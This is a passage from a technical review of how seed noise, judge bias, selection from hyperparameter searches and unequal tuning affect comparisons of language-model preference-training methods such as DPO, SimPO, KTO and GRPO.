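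Other fine-tuning studies also found that the seed can have a large effect. In the most extreme case from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, although randomness in sampling the responses contributed to the difference. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports an accuracy variance of 18.2 over five seeds on its least stable language-understanding task. If accuracy is in percentage points, that is a standard deviation of 4.3 points. No seed was consistently better across tasks, so researchers can't avoid the problem by agreeing on a good one.

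Preference training results also vary from run to run, and the amount differs widely between setups. The legal reward-model study had a spread of 0.6 points over three seeds. Huang and colleagues' DPO runs had a standard error of 2.1 points at β = 0.05 after one epoch, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between single runs. A researcher therefore can't safely use a noise estimate from another setup. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

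Adding prompts doesn't remove the noise from training seeds. Suppose the paired gap between two models has a standard error of 1.5 points from prompts and responses, and each method's true quality varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The total standard error is √(1.5² + 1² + 1²) = 2.1 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 1.5 points, because most of the remaining variance comes from the two training runs.

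In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on human preference pairs from the MultiPref dataset, using 30 seeds per method. Their method also uses a signal of how strong each preference was. The best version, which used agreement between annotators as that signal, scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, a reward-model test with data from outside MultiPref, while a standard Bradley–Terry reward model scored 52.6. The standard deviations between runs were 2.3 and 2.7 points.

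With 30 runs of each method, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 0.65, so it is very unlikely to be seed noise. If each method had been run only once, the standard error would be 3.5, and the worse method would come out ahead about 20% of the time. The seeds in this experiment determined the data order, which pairs went into the training set, and which annotator's label counted for each pair, so the spread is probably larger than for repeated runs on fixed data.

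### When different seeds produce the same run

Repeating a run with several seeds helps only if changing the seed changes the run. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a bug that made runs with different seeds identical. When training is spread over several processors, PyTorch's DistributedSampler decides which examples each processor sees and in what order. It has its own seed, which defaults to zero, and Li's code never passed it the run's seed.

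Every run therefore used the same data order. The starting weights were also the same and the calculations were deterministic, so the runs usually produced the same model. DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored exactly 51.18% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K with all three seeds. Li then fixed the fault and retrained with five methods, including KTO, which learns from separate good and bad responses instead of pairs.

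| Method | Score before the fix | Scores with three real seeds | Mean with real seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

Before the fix, the standard deviation was zero, which made the half-point gap between KTO and DPO look exact. With seeds that actually change the runs, KTO's scores range over 4.3 points. The ranking of the five methods did not change, but all five original scores are higher than the corrected means, and the original DPO and SimPO scores are higher than any of their corrected runs. The original data order may have happened to suit all five methods, which the original runs could not show because all three seed numbers used that same order.

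Even the corrected error bars are slightly too small. Li gives DPO's standard deviation as 0.61, calculated by dividing by the number of runs. The usual estimate for a sample divides by one less than that number and gives 0.75. DPO at three billion parameters has only two runs, with scores of 16.45 and 12.43, so the usual estimate raises its standard deviation from the published 2.01 to 2.84.

Another experiment in the same paper compared DPO with 19 other methods, using five seeds each. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses on all five seeds, apparently because of the same fault, yet every method's accuracy varied between seeds. Identical models with greedy decoding should give identical answers, so it is unclear what those error bars measure.

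Seed noise can also hide real gains. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but DPO's standard deviation in that experiment was 2.27. If the other method varies as much, the detectable difference is about 4.6 points at the usual 5% level, and almost 8 points at the stricter level that Li used to account for 19 comparisons. Such a test can therefore find "no significant difference" even when one method is several points better.

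### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far treat the judge's verdicts as correct. In practice, a judge model sometimes prefers the response that people would reject. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the effect on a measured win rate. Let θ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the tested model. The judge agrees with them with probability q₁ when the tested model is better and q₀ when it is worse. The measured win rate is then

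$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If a judge is right 70% of the time, whether the model truly wins or loses, a model with a true win rate of 60% will have a measured win rate of 54%. The judge correctly records a win on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of prompts and mistakenly records one on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. This judge shrinks any distance from 50% to two fifths of its true size, so a weak model with a true win rate of 25% would have a measured win rate of 40%.

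Such errors don't favour either model when the two are equally good, but they make a real difference harder to detect. It takes about 200 prompts to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%, and about 1,200 to distinguish 54% from 50%.

Judge bias is a worse problem. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the judge is biased towards length. The judge correctly labels 80% of that model's true wins but only 60% of its true losses, so the model's measured win rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60% instead of 50%. With more prompts, the confidence interval narrows around 60%, which makes the false gain look more certain.

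*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels and found such a bias. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the uncorrected figures overestimated Claude 4 Opus's win rate. One can solve the formula above for θ to correct the result:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

For the judge that is right 70% of the time, this gives (0.54 − 0.30)/0.40 = 0.60, the correct value. But dividing by 0.40 also multiplies the error in p by 2.5, and q₁ and q₀ are uncertain too because they have to be estimated from a limited set of human labels. In that study, 90% confidence intervals from this correction were between 76 and 96 points wide. Another way of combining human labels and judge verdicts gave intervals of 35 to 44 points, still far too wide to show whether a 2-point gap is real. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025)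 shows that a better choice of responses to label can narrow the intervals.

A judge may favour headings, lists and a confident tone as well as length. Preference training changes such features easily, as the runaway bold headings in Geng and colleagues' toy experiment showed. Correcting for length doesn't remove the influence of the other features, and it may not fully remove the influence of length. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 newsletter post, describes PPO models that scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still extremely wordy.

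The apparent size of a gain can also depend on the judge and the prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* trained SimPO and DPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model. With the Skywork reward model as judge, SimPO beat DPO on 58.9% of 800 prompts. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the length-corrected win rates were 15.3% for SimPO and 16.4% for DPO. That difference is too small to establish a reversal, but SimPO's clear advantage had disappeared. The two tests also used different prompts, so the judge is only one possible cause.

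### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Reporting only the best of several scores introduces an upward bias, even when each measurement is unbiased. Suppose a researcher tries n equally good configurations and reports the highest score. That score differs from the configurations' true score by the largest of the n measurement errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the earlier rule for the best of several trials gives the average value of this largest error.

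The table converts that average into percentage points for win rates near 25% on 805 prompts. The last column assumes that all configurations answer the same prompts and that their scores correlate at 0.5.

| Configurations tried | Excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess in points, separate prompts | Excess in points, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
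| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Suppose a new method gets 24 trials and its baseline gets 4, and all 28 configurations are equally good. The new method's best score will exceed the true score by an average of 1.95 standard errors, and the baseline's by 1.03. The difference is 0.92 standard errors, or 1.4 points with separate prompts. The new method also has a 24/28, or 86%, chance of producing the highest score. Ahrabian and colleagues used similarly unequal grids for SimPO and DPO.

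Shared prompts shrink the false gain because part of the error is then common to every configuration. If the 805 prompts happen to suit the starting model, all 28 scores rise together and their ranking doesn't change. The false gain comes only from the part of the error that differs between configurations. With a correlation of 0.5, that part has a standard deviation of 1.08 points instead of 1.53, and the false gain falls from 1.4 to 1.0 points. Adding seed noise of 1 point in each run brings the false gain back to about 1.4 points.

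*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* shows why a lower score on new prompts doesn't necessarily mean that selection inflated the earlier score. Its best 8-billion-parameter model won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on the 400 prompts used to select it, and 65.3% on 800 new prompts. Ten other methods compared with the same DPO model fell by an average of 2.3 points between the two sets, almost as much as the selected model's 2.7. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the change in prompts, since the DPO model did relatively better on the new ones. The selected model's lead over SimPO shrank only from 7.0 to 6.4 points.

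### What a larger search really gains

In most searches, the configurations aren't equally good, so trying more of them finds better ones as well as luckier ones. Suppose the true scores of both methods' configurations vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 2.5, and on average 2²/2.5² = 64% of a configuration's lead over the mean is real.

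| | Best of 4 | Best of 24 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured lead over the average configuration | 2.6 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Real part | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Noise | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

If the researcher retrains both winners with new seeds and tests them on new prompts, the 0.8 points from selection noise disappear on average, but the 1.5 points from the larger tuning budget remain. Those 1.5 points are a gain for someone who wants to use the model, but they aren't evidence that the new method is better, because in this example the baseline would have gained just as much from 24 trials.

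A baseline run at default settings gets the least possible tuning, with one trial and no adaptation to the new model or data. This can hurt performance substantially, as Mahadik and colleagues found when they carried settings from one dataset to another.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* took its baselines' settings from earlier development or the literature and did not retune them exhaustively. One baseline, β-DPO, is meant to improve on DPO by adapting β during training. At 8 billion parameters, it won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO, and its responses were more than twice as long. A loss that large suggests that its settings didn't suit the new setup, so beating this baseline is weak evidence for any method.

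"Default" can also be ambiguous. Li says that the DPO variants ran with their published defaults, but the paper's list of settings gives SimPO a β of 0.1 and a target margin γ of 0.5. Meng and colleagues used β from 2 to 2.5. At β = 0.1, the chosen response's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected response's by 5 to reach the target, whereas the difference in the earlier example was 0.325. SimPO's poor scores on the smaller models may partly reflect this choice of β.

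### Tuning on the benchmark that appears in the results

A researcher who repeatedly changes a setting and keeps the change if the benchmark score rises is picking the best of several noisy results, just as in a formal sweep. If the final results use the same benchmark, its prompts have served as validation data, and the reported score is likely to be too high. Researchers seldom report how many changes they tried, so readers can't calculate the excess.

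Kaufmann and colleagues disclose that they chose their main hyperparameters through manual exploration, with feedback from RewardBench 2, which is also their main out-of-distribution test. They acknowledge that their absolute scores may be optimistic, but say that the tuning was small in scale and that several settings hardly mattered. They also used identical settings for the baseline and every version of their method, and in a sensitivity analysis these settings were favourable for both.

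The defence is fairly convincing for the comparison between methods. The methods share settings, so the new one didn't get its own hyperparameter search, and averaging 30 runs per method removes most of the variation between random seeds. Averaging can't remove any overfitting of the chosen settings to the particular prompts in RewardBench 2. Identical settings could still favour one method if the researchers mostly watched that method's score while tuning, although the sensitivity analysis makes this less likely.

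The number of epochs shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. These are the Bradley–Terry baseline's average scores on the two test sets:

| Training length | MultiPref test set | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two epochs | 74.2 | 51.1 |
| Three epochs | 70.9 | 52.6 |

The main experiments used three epochs, the setting favoured by tuning on RewardBench 2, but this lowers the baseline's MultiPref score by 3.3 points. Kaufmann and colleagues report both versions. They suggest that in the third epoch the model learned to detect off-topic answers, which improves its RewardBench 2 score, but overfitted other patterns in the training data. If so, three epochs is a better setting for RewardBench 2 but not in general.

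### What a confidence interval leaves out

Confidence intervals computed by resampling the test prompts, like those in the earlier twelve-run sweep, use only the winning run's results. They therefore leave out variation between training seeds and can't correct for the run having been chosen because it scored best.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* states that its intervals are "conditional on the trained checkpoints and unadjusted for selection or multiple comparisons", and every method in its main tables has a single seed. Each win rate compares a model with the same DPO model, so it depends on two training runs. If that DPO run was unusually weak by chance, every other method looks better, no matter how many prompts are used.

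Suppose each of the two runs adds seed noise of 2 points to the win rate, a figure chosen for illustration. These are the results for three versions of the paper's method at 1 billion parameters, on 800 prompts:

| Version | Win rate against DPO | Published interval | Interval with assumed seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage-only | 56.9 | 53.6 to 60.3 | 50.5 to 63.4 |
| Whole-residual | 55.9 | 52.4 to 59.3 | 49.4 to 62.4 |
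| Whole-residual with length normalisation | 61.5 | 58.1 to 64.8 | 55.0 to 68.0 |

The length-normalised version still looks clearly better than DPO, but the evidence for the other two becomes marginal.

Choosing the configuration with the highest score shifts its confidence interval upward without widening it. If 24 configurations are equally good and their errors are independent, the top scorer's 95% interval lies entirely above its true score in 46% of searches, compared with 2.5% for a configuration chosen in advance.

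## What remains of the differences between methods under equal conditions

Treating every method alike removes many of the false gains that come from noise and unequal tuning. Three large studies have compared methods this way. They disagree about how much the choice of loss matters, partly because they held different conditions equal.

### Equal settings and equal tuning budgets

Researchers can compare methods at equal settings, using the same learning rate, number of epochs and, where a method has one, β. They can also give each method an equal tuning budget, trying the same number of configurations for each and comparing each method's best result.

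Comparing methods at the same settings saves compute, but it only shows which method does best at those settings. In Lee, Ko and colleagues' comparison, for example, PiSSA and plain LoRA tied when each used its own best learning rate, but a single shared rate could have made either one look better.

A shared β is even harder to justify. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, the best β ranged from 0.0003 to 1, because the methods multiply it by quantities on different scales. The best learning rate also depends on model size. Mahadik and colleagues estimated it for DPO at five sizes of Qwen3. It was higher at 1.7 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion, then declined as model size increased to 14 billion. A method that uses one learning rate across model sizes can therefore be better tuned at some sizes than at others.

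A comparison can give two methods the same number of trials and still be unfair if only one method's grid covers the settings where it works, a problem that also affects Ahrabian and colleagues' comparison. Researchers must also decide how to measure which setting is best. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Mahadik and colleagues found that a learning rate of 4×10⁻⁷ did best on chat benchmarks, while 2×10⁻⁶ did best on benchmarks with fixed answers.

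### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues sort direct alignment methods by how the two responses enter the loss. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between their scores, as in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. A pointwise loss handles each response separately, pushing the chosen one's score up and the rejected one's down. They class ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), NCA (noise contrastive alignment), APO-Zero (a version of anchored preference optimisation) and Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) as pointwise.

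With s for the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model, a simple pointwise loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{point}} = -\log\sigma(\beta s_c) - \log\sigma(-\beta s_r)$$

ASFT has this form, with log-odds in place of log-ratios. In one version of the running example, the chosen response gains 5 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 8. In the other, they lose 4 and 17. DPO gives both versions the same loss because the margin is 13 in each. The pointwise loss at β = 0.1 rises from 0.845 in the first version to 1.081 in the second, because it penalises the fall in the chosen response's probability.

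That looks like an advantage for pointwise losses, since DPO leaves this fall unchecked. The experiments nevertheless favoured pairwise losses.

### Eight methods with separate searches

In their main experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained each model with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, and then for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The planned search covered at least six values of β and four learning rates per method, from 3×10⁻⁷ to 1×10⁻⁶. All the experiments together took about 651 GPU-days.

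These are the best results for Llama 3.1 8B. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and the number of configurations follows from the grids described in the paper.

| Method | Loss | Configurations | Best learning rate | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 26.82 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 28.18 | 19.1 |
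| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 6×10⁻⁷ | 1.0 | 27.65 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 28.25 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 3×10⁻⁷ | 0.003 | 23.15 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 3×10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 | 23.21 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 3×10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 | 23.19 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 7×10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 20.82 | 13.5 |

Most of the advantages claimed for individual methods disappear under equal conditions. The four pairwise methods score within 1.4 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO's first place is especially uncertain because it depends on a single configuration. Its best three configurations average 25.67, but the second and third average only about 24.4, the lowest such average of any pairwise method.

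The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is larger, at 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. To test it, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of dividing eight methods into two groups of four. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the first group outperforms the second at least as strongly as the pairwise methods outperform the pointwise ones. When every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, only the real division meets this condition, so p is 1/70, or 0.014.

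The smallest value the test can produce is 0.014, however large the gap. It also gave 0.014 on Arena-Hard for Llama 3.2 3B, where the gap was only 1.4 points. At 8B, all four measures reached 0.014, including MT-Bench, a set of chat questions scored by a different judge. But all four measures come from the same eight models, so they aren't four independent confirmations. The instruction-following results also lack repeated training runs with different seeds, and the test doesn't account for variation between seeds.

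The tuning budgets weren't equal either. SimPO was run at only one learning rate because Meng and colleagues had already tuned it at this scale on the same data. DPO and IPO were not run at the lowest learning rate after their scores had fallen steadily as the rate decreased. The pointwise methods had 112 configurations in total and the pairwise methods had 67, so picking the best of many noisy scores should have favoured the pointwise group.

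However, the range of learning rates tested may have hurt that group's results. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate on the grid and might have done better at a lower one. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, so they might also have gained from a wider search.

ORPO and ASFT offer a cleaner comparison because they use the same log-odds score, had the same number of configurations, and have their best settings inside the grid. ORPO still leads by 7.4 points, or by 5.4 when each method's three best configurations are averaged. Gorbatovski and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with two other scores. One comes from AlphaPO, which adds a parameter that changes the shape of SimPO's reward. The other is a forward-KL score, which uses the ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ instead of a logarithm.

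| Score | Model and test | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.67 | 10.63 |
| Log-odds | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 28.25 | 20.82 |
| Log-odds | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 29.66 | 29.03 |
| Log-odds | Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 32.77 | 30.78 |
| AlphaPO | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 29.45 | 29.22 |
| AlphaPO | Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 31.58 | 29.23 |
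| Forward KL | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 26.73 | 26.43 |
| Forward KL | Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 28.39 | 27.50 |

The mathematics figures are average success rates over six benchmarks with checkable answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain them. The pairwise version scores higher in every row, though several gaps at the smaller sizes are within noise. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with Mistral 7B.

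Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the type of loss matters most and the score function is secondary. This holds for log-ratios and log-odds but not for forward KL. At 14B, the pairwise forward-KL method scored 4.4 points below DPO and also below all four standard pointwise methods. Its hyperparameter search was smaller than theirs, covering one learning rate and six values of β, but a poor score function can apparently reduce performance more than a pointwise loss does.

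### Why pointwise losses might fall behind

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call prompt bias, the average score a model gives all the responses to one prompt. Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses in a pair generally changes a pointwise loss but leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so pointwise training also pushes the model to correct its average score on each prompt. This uses some of the model's capacity without improving its ranking of the responses.

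Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt have scores of 3 and 1, with β = 1. The pointwise loss above is 1.36. Lowering both scores by 2 reduces it to 0.63, even though the gap between them is still 2. The pairwise loss stays at 0.127.

One experiment tested the idea on synthetic data, using a tiny network with one to eight hidden units. For half the prompts, both responses received the same bonus. Without the bonus, all the losses gave the same accuracy. With it, pairwise losses were more accurate than the others at about three hidden units, but the difference disappeared once the network had more than four.

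On this account, the type of loss matters only for tasks of intermediate difficulty. An easy task leaves the model enough capacity for both jobs, while on a hard task it can't correct the bias. Gorbatovski and colleagues count summarisation with the 3B model as easy; seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons there. They count UltraFeedback with the same model as hard.

The intermediate cases are identified by their results. Nothing in the theory predicts that mathematics should separate the losses at 14 billion parameters but hardly at 7 billion. But the simpler explanation, that the 3B model improved too little for any gap to show, isn't sufficient, because the relative gap grew as well. On AlpacaEval 2, the pointwise methods achieved 92% of the pairwise methods' average gain over the SFT model at 3B, but only 71% at 8B. Cal-DPO also contains both pairwise and pointwise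 terms, so the two groups are less cleanly divided than the theory requires.

### What β and the SFT stage contribute

In their original form, ORPO and ASFT combine SFT and preference training in one stage and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave both methods a separate SFT stage, removed the SFT term from the preference loss, and multiplied the log-odds by β. Setting β to 1 recovers the original preference term.

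The separate SFT stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4% in the same set-up. ASFT improved from 14.5% to 16.4%. ORPO reached only 13.4% when it started from an SFT model but kept the SFT term in its loss, so the starting point alone wasn't enough.

Tuning β then added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on Llama 3.1 8B. On summarisation with the 3B model, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. Part of the gain comes from picking the best of about six noisy results, but prompt noise alone would account for no more than about a point on AlpacaEval 2. ASFT's original form has an effective β of 1, which was a poor value for these models. In a comparison that kept this value, ASFT's weak results would have been wrongly attributed to its loss function.

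They also varied the amount of SFT data from 1% to 100% of UltraChat. All eight methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with roughly 10% of it, or about 21,000 conversations, and much of the benefit had appeared by 5%. Preference training kept the settings that had worked best after SFT on the full dataset. Retuning for the smaller SFT sets could only have improved their scores, so the result doesn't depend on favourable tuning. It applies only to the amount of SFT data, since preference training used all of UltraFeedback every time.

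With 1% to 5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than most other methods. The paper also reports that methods with a reference model were less likely to deteriorate at unsuitable settings, although their best scores were no higher. Methods with equal best scores can therefore still differ in their sensitivity to hyperparameters.

### Seventeen algorithms on one grid

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of methods, including reinforcement learning. It reports more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful, harmless answers. The summarisation task had two versions with different reward models.

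The researchers planned to test each algorithm in 27 configurations per task, combining three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of an algorithm-specific setting, so the tuning budgets were nearly equal. They selected the best runs by reward and by ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. They then measured win rates against the SFT model, using a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as judge. Selected results follow, in percent.

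| Algorithm | Summarisation | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method that subtracts a baseline, an expected reward, from each response's reward and then raises the probability of high-reward responses. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several responses it generated.

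Each win rate rests on 200 prompts, which Spangher and colleagues chose for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but they put their judge's accuracy at 70%. If the judge errs equally in both directions, a method must truly win 75% of the time to have a measured win rate of 60%, about the smallest that 200 prompts can reliably distinguish from 50%. The evidence for differences between algorithms is weaker, since GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summarisation is only about 1.3 standard errors if the errors in the two win rates are independent.

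IPO's fall from 69% to 51% is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, yet Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms. The learning rate chosen for IPO on the second task was ten times the one chosen for summarisation with the learned reward model. A run selected for its high reward may have been over-optimised, though the win rates alone can't confirm this.

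The learning-rate grid is the most serious weakness. Its stated rates were 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The published table of best settings has 48 entries for 16 algorithms. The best learning rate is 10⁻⁷, the lowest on the grid, in 33 entries and 10⁻⁵ in none. Spangher and colleagues take this as support for cautious updates. It also means that the best rate for many algorithms may lie below the grid. If so, the ranking partly reflects how well each algorithm tolerates a rate that is too high.

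Nine other entries give a best rate of 5×10⁻⁷, which isn't on the stated grid. The grid also implies fewer than 1,400 runs for 17 algorithms and three task set-ups, short of 3,500. Some algorithms evidently had a search that the paper doesn't describe, so readers can't check whether the budgets were equal.

The paper's table doesn't support its claim that the best KL weights tended to be low. The lowest weight was best in 17 cases, the middle one in 16 and the highest in 15. One would expect such an even spread if the penalty hardly mattered at such low learning rates, though different algorithms may also need different weights.

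The DPO tested here is an online version that collects new preferences during training, so its good result doesn't show that DPO on a fixed set of pairs would match GRPO or REINFORCE.

### Twenty DPO variants at equal settings

Li reaches the most sceptical conclusion, that changing the loss makes a difference of about 1 point while changing model size makes a difference of about 50. The main evidence is the five-seed comparison of DPO with 19 other methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training used preference pairs made from GSM8K's training problems, and testing used its test problems.

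After correction for 19 comparisons, no method scored statistically significantly higher than DPO's 49.8%, and SimPO scored significantly lower, at 38.2%. Some of the nonsignificant gains were still sizeable. ORPO scored 53.9%, a lead of 4.1 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 7), but the p-value of 0.0134 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. With the same means and spreads, about seven seeds per method would have been enough to make this lead significant.

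The experiment holds settings equal across variants but does not tune them for each one. All variants share a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the other settings are published defaults. Li defends the defaults as realistic and argues that tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results make that doubtful, since tuning β alone improved ASFT by 8.3 points at 8B.

SimPO shows the problem most clearly. Li's runs used a γ/β ratio of 5, ten times what SimPO's developers recommend, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues. Hardly any preference pairs reach a margin that large, so nearly all of them keep producing gradients at almost full strength, with no reference model to limit the drift. SimPO's poor score is therefore weak evidence about the loss itself. According to *ξ-DPO* (2026), β and γ are difficult to set even with deliberate tuning.

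### Do the rankings really reverse at 7B?

Li's other main finding is that the order of the methods reverses between 3 and 7 billion parameters. SFT was best and SimPO worst at 3B, while SimPO was best and SFT worst at 7B. The scores depend heavily on how the evaluation reads an answer. Strict matching requires a set format, whereas flexible extraction also accepts a number found elsewhere in the text. These are accuracies on GSM8K in percent, from the original runs:

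| Model | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | not reported |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SFT and DPO seem to improve the 3B model under strict matching, but under flexible extraction every trained version in the table scores at least 18 points lower than the model before training. The 3B ranking therefore mostly reflects how training changed the format of the answers, and perhaps which method harmed the model least.

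At 7B, SimPO ranks first of five methods under strict matching but fourth under flexible extraction. The flexible score probably understates its ability, because an answer that passes strict matching is correct even if the flexible rule picks out another number. The higher of each method's two scores is 85.8% for SimPO, 85.0% for DPO, 83.1% for IPO, 82.5% for KTO and 80.3% for SFT. On these scores, the range is 5.5 points instead of 9.4, and SimPO's lead over DPO is within noise.

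The 7B runs also used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes trained all the weights. Since LoRA needs a higher learning rate to change the weights as much, the shared rate of 10⁻⁶ may have had a much weaker effect at 7B. This could explain why SFT gained only 0.6 points there. SimPO's pairs keep contributing to the gradient throughout training at these settings, so it may have gained the most because it changed the weights the most.

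Li anticipated the objection and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at 3B, finding almost no difference. But two of the three LoRA scores in that test, 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO, are identical to those of the original full fine-tuning runs. Two exact matches in three comparisons could be a coincidence, but an unusual one. Until someone repeats the test, the reversal could be due to model size, LoRA, answer format or a combination of them.

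Li also reports that five of the methods trained at 1.5B differ by only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder benchmark with 5,000 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so we can't conclude anything from the change in ranking between GSM8K and MATH. The small range does suggest that the large differences on GSM8K don't carry over to harder problems.

### How much the loss matters

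Li compares DPO variants with variants of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. In a controlled study, most of those older variants did no better than the original. The comparison is reasonable for pairwise losses that have each had a proper hyperparameter search, but it doesn't extend to every loss. Li's estimate of 1 point is also hard to reconcile with a table in which the 20 methods span 15.7 points.

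Gorbatovski and colleagues' results put several choices on one scale, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Preference training after SFT, weakest to strongest method | 10.6 to 18.0 |
| A separate SFT stage for ORPO | 9.3 |
| Tuning ASFT's β instead of leaving it at 1 | 8.3 |
| A pairwise loss instead of a pointwise one, on average | 5.1 |
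| Tuning ORPO's β instead of leaving it at 1 | 3.5 |
| The best pairwise method instead of the worst | 1.4 |

The gain from a separate SFT stage was measured in a set-up with different SFT data, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest. Even so, someone with a limited budget would probably gain more from tuning DPO than from trying three more pairwise losses. Choosing a pairwise loss over a pointwise one looks worthwhile at 8B and requires nothing extra. With standard errors of 0.8, the true difference between two pairwise methods could still be 3 points, so the 1.4-point range among them doesn't prove that they are equal.

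The advantage of pairwise losses seems to lack an independent replication, and the other two comparisons offer only indirect evidence. In Li's experiment, DPO scored between Cal-DPO (52.2%) and APO (48.1%). This is weak evidence against the advantage, because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and neither Cal-DPO nor APO had its own hyperparameter search.

Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their claim to fixed sets of preference pairs, and results from Spangher and colleagues suggest they are right to. When Spangher and colleagues tested methods on helpful and harmless answers, KTO, which scores each response separately, won 59% of comparisons with the SFT model. The pairwise methods IPO and SLiC won 51% and 52%, while online DPO won 69%. However, the best learning rates were so often at the edge of the grid that these differences may be due as much to tuning as to the losses.

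## Methods designed to need less tuning

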